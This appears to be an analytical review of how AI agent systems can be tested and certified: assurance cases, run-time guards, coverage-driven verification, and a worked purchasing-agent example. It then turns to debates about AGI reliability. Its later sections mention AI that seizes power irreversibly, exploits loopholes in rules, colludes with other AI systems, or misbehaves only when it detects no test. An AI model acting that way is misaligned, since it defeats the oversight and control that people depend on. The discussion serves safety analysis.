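| Stability | Results stay current until someone declares a change | Memory changes behaviour without any declaration |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities |
| Composability | Tests of the parts are a guide to the whole | Agents write the messages that connect them during the run |
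| Supervisability | A person can understand the system and intervene in time | The system changes and acts faster than its supervisor can follow |

Richard and colleagues identify the problem of supervision but don't assess methods for solving it, because that requires experiments with human subjects, which their documents don't cover. The human-factors research they cite found that more automation tends to improve routine performance but makes people slower to recover when the automation fails. It also found that the time available to intervene is one of the best predictors of whether a person takes over successfully, and often matters more than experience. A high approval rate is hard to interpret, since officers may approve nearly everything because the options are good or out of habit. Richard and colleagues therefore want testers to record when operators reject a recommendation and why.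 They argue that until someone sets criteria for adequate supervision, promises of human oversight rest on an operator being present, without evidence that the operator is in control.

### Ten narrower claims

For the other three groups, Richard and colleagues worked out what a tester would have to establish for the argument to survive. They arrived at ten claims, each of which would leave something unproved even with good evidence:

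| Group | Claim | What would remain unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | The agent merits trust in one stated role and setting | Its behaviour outside that role, and whether the description of the setting is complete |
| Specifiability | Testers can recognise an unsafe plan even when the final answer looks acceptable | That anyone can fully specify good open-ended reasoning |
| Specifiability | Software checks high-consequence actions against rules before they take effect | That the rules cover every harmful action |
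| Stability | Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation | Whether the change is an improvement |
| Stability | Testers can trace a change to its source and judge whether it was warranted | The true cause, if the logs show only what the agent consulted |
| Stability | A correction reaches everything that depended on the error, in time | That no harm occurs before the last copy changes |
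| Composability | Testers have established the evidence again for the whole group and can explain any departure from the tests of its parts | Behaviour in combinations and scenarios that nobody tested |
| Composability | Testers can observe and probe the messages between agents | That a well-formed message is also correct |
| Composability | Testers can trace a group's failure to its origin and measure how errors spread | How kinds of error that nobody planted would spread |
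| Composability | Testers can detect new capabilities or goals that emerge in the group | That the warning signs are reliable, since nobody has validated the thresholds |

For each of the ten claims, Richard and colleagues ask only whether testers can measure the property, and leave it to the authority to decide what result is acceptable. They think better methods could support bounded roles, checks on whole trajectories, run-time constraints and a declared range of variation between runs.

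To certify a bounded role, the authority starts with a declaration of the tasks, settings and permissions, much like the operational design domain of a self-driving car. Testers sample scenarios from the declaration and can report how much of it they covered. But full coverage is little help if the declaration omits a condition such as jammed radios. Battlefields are harder to describe than roads because an enemy has an incentive to create situations that nobody listed.

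The role must also belong to a particular application. In *Validity Is What You Need*, Benthall and Clark (2025) doubt that any amount of general test performance can validate an AI system for one company's use, because the developer of the underlying model doesn't know that company's goals and circumstances. They work for Monitaur, a vendor of AI governance software, so they have an interest in this conclusion. But aviation follows the same principle. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft.

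Run-time constraints can support the strongest claims, because a hard limit holds whatever the agents decide. Richard and colleagues describe a design in which developers formally verify a policy before deployment, and the software then only has to check each action against it. Other rules can't be absolute because a model's output varies. For these, a contract can state a probability of compliance, for example that the agent will ask for confirmation in at least 99 per cent of the runs that require it. This statistical claim needs as much testing as any other. Neither kind of constraint shows that the agents do useful work.

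To declare how much runs vary, testers repeat the same tasks with the same model, tools and starting memory. An average success rate isn't enough, because it doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. If a group of agents attempts 100 tasks 20 times each and succeeds in 95 per cent of the runs, it may fail occasionally on every task, or it may fail every time on five tasks and never on the rest. In the second case the operator can give those five tasks to people, but that remedy isn't available when any task could fail. The declared range applies only to the starting memory that the testers used.

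The review has limits beyond its reliance on public documents and on inference instead of experiments. Richard and colleagues chose their interviewees from personal contacts, and they share their set of 240 practices only on request, so readers can't easily check how they derived the eight assumptions from it. Many of the methods behind the ten claims come from preprints, and nobody has validated them in military command. The review is therefore more useful as a list of questions for an assessor than as evidence of how often current tests mislead people.

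### A claim about purchasing agents

Suppose a company wants approval for three purchasing agents. One turns staff requests into specifications, another collects quotes, and the last places orders. No authority could certify that "this group of purchasing agents is safe", because nobody has agreed what observation would refute it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which is about robots, recommends that the main claim name the versions, tasks, tools, operating conditions, authority and acceptable risk. With invented figures, the company's case might look like this:

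| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 order in 100 is wrong, meaning the wrong item, the wrong quantity, or a price more than 10% above the best valid quote. No order exceeds £2,000, and no day's orders exceed £10,000. |
| Conditions | Version 3 of all three agents with their tested tools; laboratory supplies with a catalogue number; 40 approved suppliers; one site; about 500 orders a week; memory restored to the tested version every night |
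| Evidence on errors | 1,000 past requests, each run once through the whole group, produced 4 wrong orders |
| Evidence on variation | 50 requests, each run 20 times; the price of each varied by less than 5% |
| Evidence on spending | Ordinary code outside the agents enforces both limits, and testers failed to get round it with any of the agents' tools |
| Remaining uncertainty | Suppliers may learn how the agents choose and change their listings to suit; new kinds of request may appear |
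| Owner of that uncertainty | The head of purchasing |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or at once if an agent, a tool or the supplier list changes, or if staff check 100 random orders in a week and find three or more wrong |

Four errors in 1,000 orders give an upper limit on the error rate of about 0.9 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the evidence only just supports the claim and would not support a claimed rate of 1 in 200. At 500 orders a week, the claim allows about five wrong orders a week, and the head of purchasing has to decide whether that is tolerable. The spending limit caps the loss even if the true error rate is far higher than estimated. If someone reviews all the orders every two days, the agents can waste at most £20,000 between reviews.

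The weekly check balances missed problems against false alarms. If the true error rate stays at 0.4 per cent, the check will suspend the agents in fewer than 1 week in 100. If the rate rises to 5 per cent, a single week's check has about an 88 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

The argument still has to connect past requests with those of the next 90 days. The company can use its records to check whether the two sets of requests are of the same kind. It can't rule out in advance that suppliers will learn what wins orders, so this defeater stays in the case as an accepted risk.

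*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule that no evidence carries over from one deployment to another. This seems too strict for a second site with the same suppliers and similar requests, where the first site's results would be informative. But the rule would stop a vendor from using one good result to sell the agents everywhere. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI systems may change too quickly for people to keep the assurance cases up to date by hand, and recommends tracking the agents' authority and any event that would invalidate the evidence.

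### The dispute about present systems

The purchasing claim tolerates one error in a hundred. Engineers disagree about whether similar methods can support claims about systems whose errors kill people.

The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) compares the 3 per cent error rate of the best image classifier it cites, measured on a standard benchmark, with the one-in-a-billion error rate commonly required of safety-critical systems. The comparison is rough, because the benchmark counts errors per image and safety requirements often count them per hour of operation. The committee proposes building systems that are safer than their parts, for instance by adding radar to a camera. If each sensor missed 3 per cent of obstacles and their errors were independent, the chance that six sensors would all miss the same obstacle would be below one in a billion.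 In practice, the errors may not be independent, because heavy rain could affect several sensors at once.

The committee also explains why more training may not close the gap. The training data serve as the specification for a learned component, and they can never cover every input. Training also tends to improve accuracy on common cases at the expense of rare ones. Designers can add a detector for unfamiliar objects, but testers can try it only on examples they already have. The National Academies point out that no test before deployment can establish that those examples represent the unfamiliar objects the system will encounter.

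The problem of unfamiliar cases applies to the purchasing agents too, because they will also receive requests unlike any that the company collected. A defender of present agents could fairly say that buying laboratory supplies doesn't require an error rate of one in a billion, and that the committee studied physical systems such as cars and medical robots, using knowledge up to the end of 2024.

Hollander (2025), who led the creation of three verification standards, is more optimistic. Makers of chips and self-driving cars can't test every situation either, so they use *coverage-driven verification*. They choose the dimensions that matter, such as weather and type of road, and generate large numbers of partly random scenarios. They record how often each combination came up and how often the system failed in it. As in combinatorial testing, a team can start with pairs of values instead of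 full combinations. The purchasing team might discover that its tests included many urgent requests and many foreign suppliers but hardly any urgent requests to foreign suppliers. It would then generate more of those, and if the system failed in any of them, the team might find a new dimension to add.

This approach is useful because engineers can apply it without understanding how the system works inside. Some carmakers already use it for driving software trained as a single network, with no separate modules to check. But the record covers only dimensions that somebody thought of, so it can look complete while an important one is missing. Hollander also accepts that the method is less useful for security than for safety, because an average failure rate means little when an attacker can choose the worst case. It would also be less useful for an agent that misbehaves only when it sees no sign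 of a test.

Bloomfield and Rushby worry more about the requirements than about the tests. In traditional safety engineering, engineers describe the environment, identify the hazards, write safety requirements, check that these deal with every hazard, and then verify that the system meets the requirements. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of that last step. The fault has been in the requirements, as in the Boeing 737 crashes, where the designers had not dealt with the failure of a single sensor. If AI follows the same pattern, proving more properties of the code around an agent would do little to prevent accidents caused by faulty requirements, which would be the usual kind.

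They think AI assurance might fail by addressing the wrong risks, by using techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or by not explaining its claims to the public. In their view, random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) give very low confidence, and trying harder with the same methods won't make AI as reliable as an aircraft. They would instead surround the AI model with simple, well-verified guards and independently developed backups.

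Guards are most useful where checking an answer is easier than producing it, as with a spending limit. A guard that recognises a bad military plan is much harder to write, and its requirements could omit a hazard. These difficulties limit what guards can do, but they don't show that another method would do better. They may be a reason not to give an agent a critical job that no guard can check.

### The dispute about far more capable systems

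*Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (Byrnes, 2026) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Byrnes was replying to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who had urged AI safety researchers to adopt the best practices of other engineering fields. Achiam pictured hundreds of pages of specifications, with acceptable error tolerances for each area of use.

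Byrnes used to work at an engineering firm where colleagues built missile guidance systems and a sensor for the Parker Solar Probe, which flies through the sun's outer atmosphere. These engineers knew exactly what each part had to do and in what conditions. Their models predicted the performance of the whole system from the tolerances of its components, and they designed tests that gave detailed measurements to compare with those models, not just a pass or a fail.

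None of this seems possible for an AGI that founds and runs a company as Jeff Bezos did. In 1994, nobody could have specified how Amazon should run a cloud-computing business, because that kind of business didn't exist. Byrnes argues that such an AGI would be valuable because it could do things that nobody knew how to specify.

Byrnes still considers the engineering practices the bare minimum for a system that has to work on the first try. The solar probe's sensor had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and an AGI would have to behave well the first time it had a chance to seize power irreversibly. He admits that he doesn't know how to apply the practices to an AGI, and suggests that the specification might have to describe the AGI's motives instead of its actions.

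One objection is that people need only specify what an AGI must not do, such as break the law. Byrnes replies that a capable system held to the letter of a list would find loopholes, however long the list was. If it reliably followed the spirit of the rules, one line telling it not to do bad things would work as well as 300 pages. This is a good argument against relying on long lists, but it doesn't apply as well to physical limits. Troynikov, a reader who replied to Byrnes, proposes limiting an AGI's computing power and electricity, which engineers can measure. Troynikov's example is an isolated switch that cuts power to the AGI's data centre. Such a switch is simple enough for ordinary reliability engineering, but people would still have to recognise in time that they needed to use it.

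Another reader proposed making AI highly reliable at much narrower tasks, such as making a single use of a language model resist certain attacks 99.99 per cent of the time. Byrnes compares this to engineering a car for slow driving on a warm, dry, indoor track. The car may be reliable there and still fail at high speed in cold rain. To predict how it will perform in the rain without testing it there, engineers need to understand how it works, and nobody understands AI models well enough for that. Operators of present agents can restrict them to the conditions they were tested in, as the purchasing claim does with its limits on suppliers and spending. But Byrnes expects people to want an AGI for exactly the conditions that nobody can test safely.

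The two sides also disagree about how much researchers can learn from present systems. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) predicts that future AI will largely be scaled-up versions of current models, and concludes that researchers can develop and evaluate safety methods now. For the same reason, it considers methods that show no sign of working today unlikely to work later. Byrnes expects AGI to be a different kind of system, one that keeps learning as people do. He adds that even gradual progress would not remove the problem, because millions of AGIs acting freely in the world would differ greatly from anything in a safe test.

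Hollander would have an AGI design a bounded "machine" for a particular job, such as driving a car, rather than run the company itself. The machine would be verified with large-scale simulation, coverage measurements and a safety case that people can audit. People could veto its deployment, and every new version would go through the same process. The company could then certify the machine much as it would the purchasing agents.

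That certificate would not cover the AGI that designs the machine and helps verify it. Hollander acknowledges that his method depends on the AGI's obedience and on incentives that keep AI systems from colluding, and that it offers only partial assurance when developers are in a hurry. Byrnes also points to an enormous financial incentive to build AI that runs companies by itself, which would tempt people to skip the bounded machine.

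Experience with current agents can help settle how well coverage measurements and guards work, because people can compare their predictions with failures in use. But it can't show whether people will keep a far more capable system within a bounded role when they could profit from letting it act freely.
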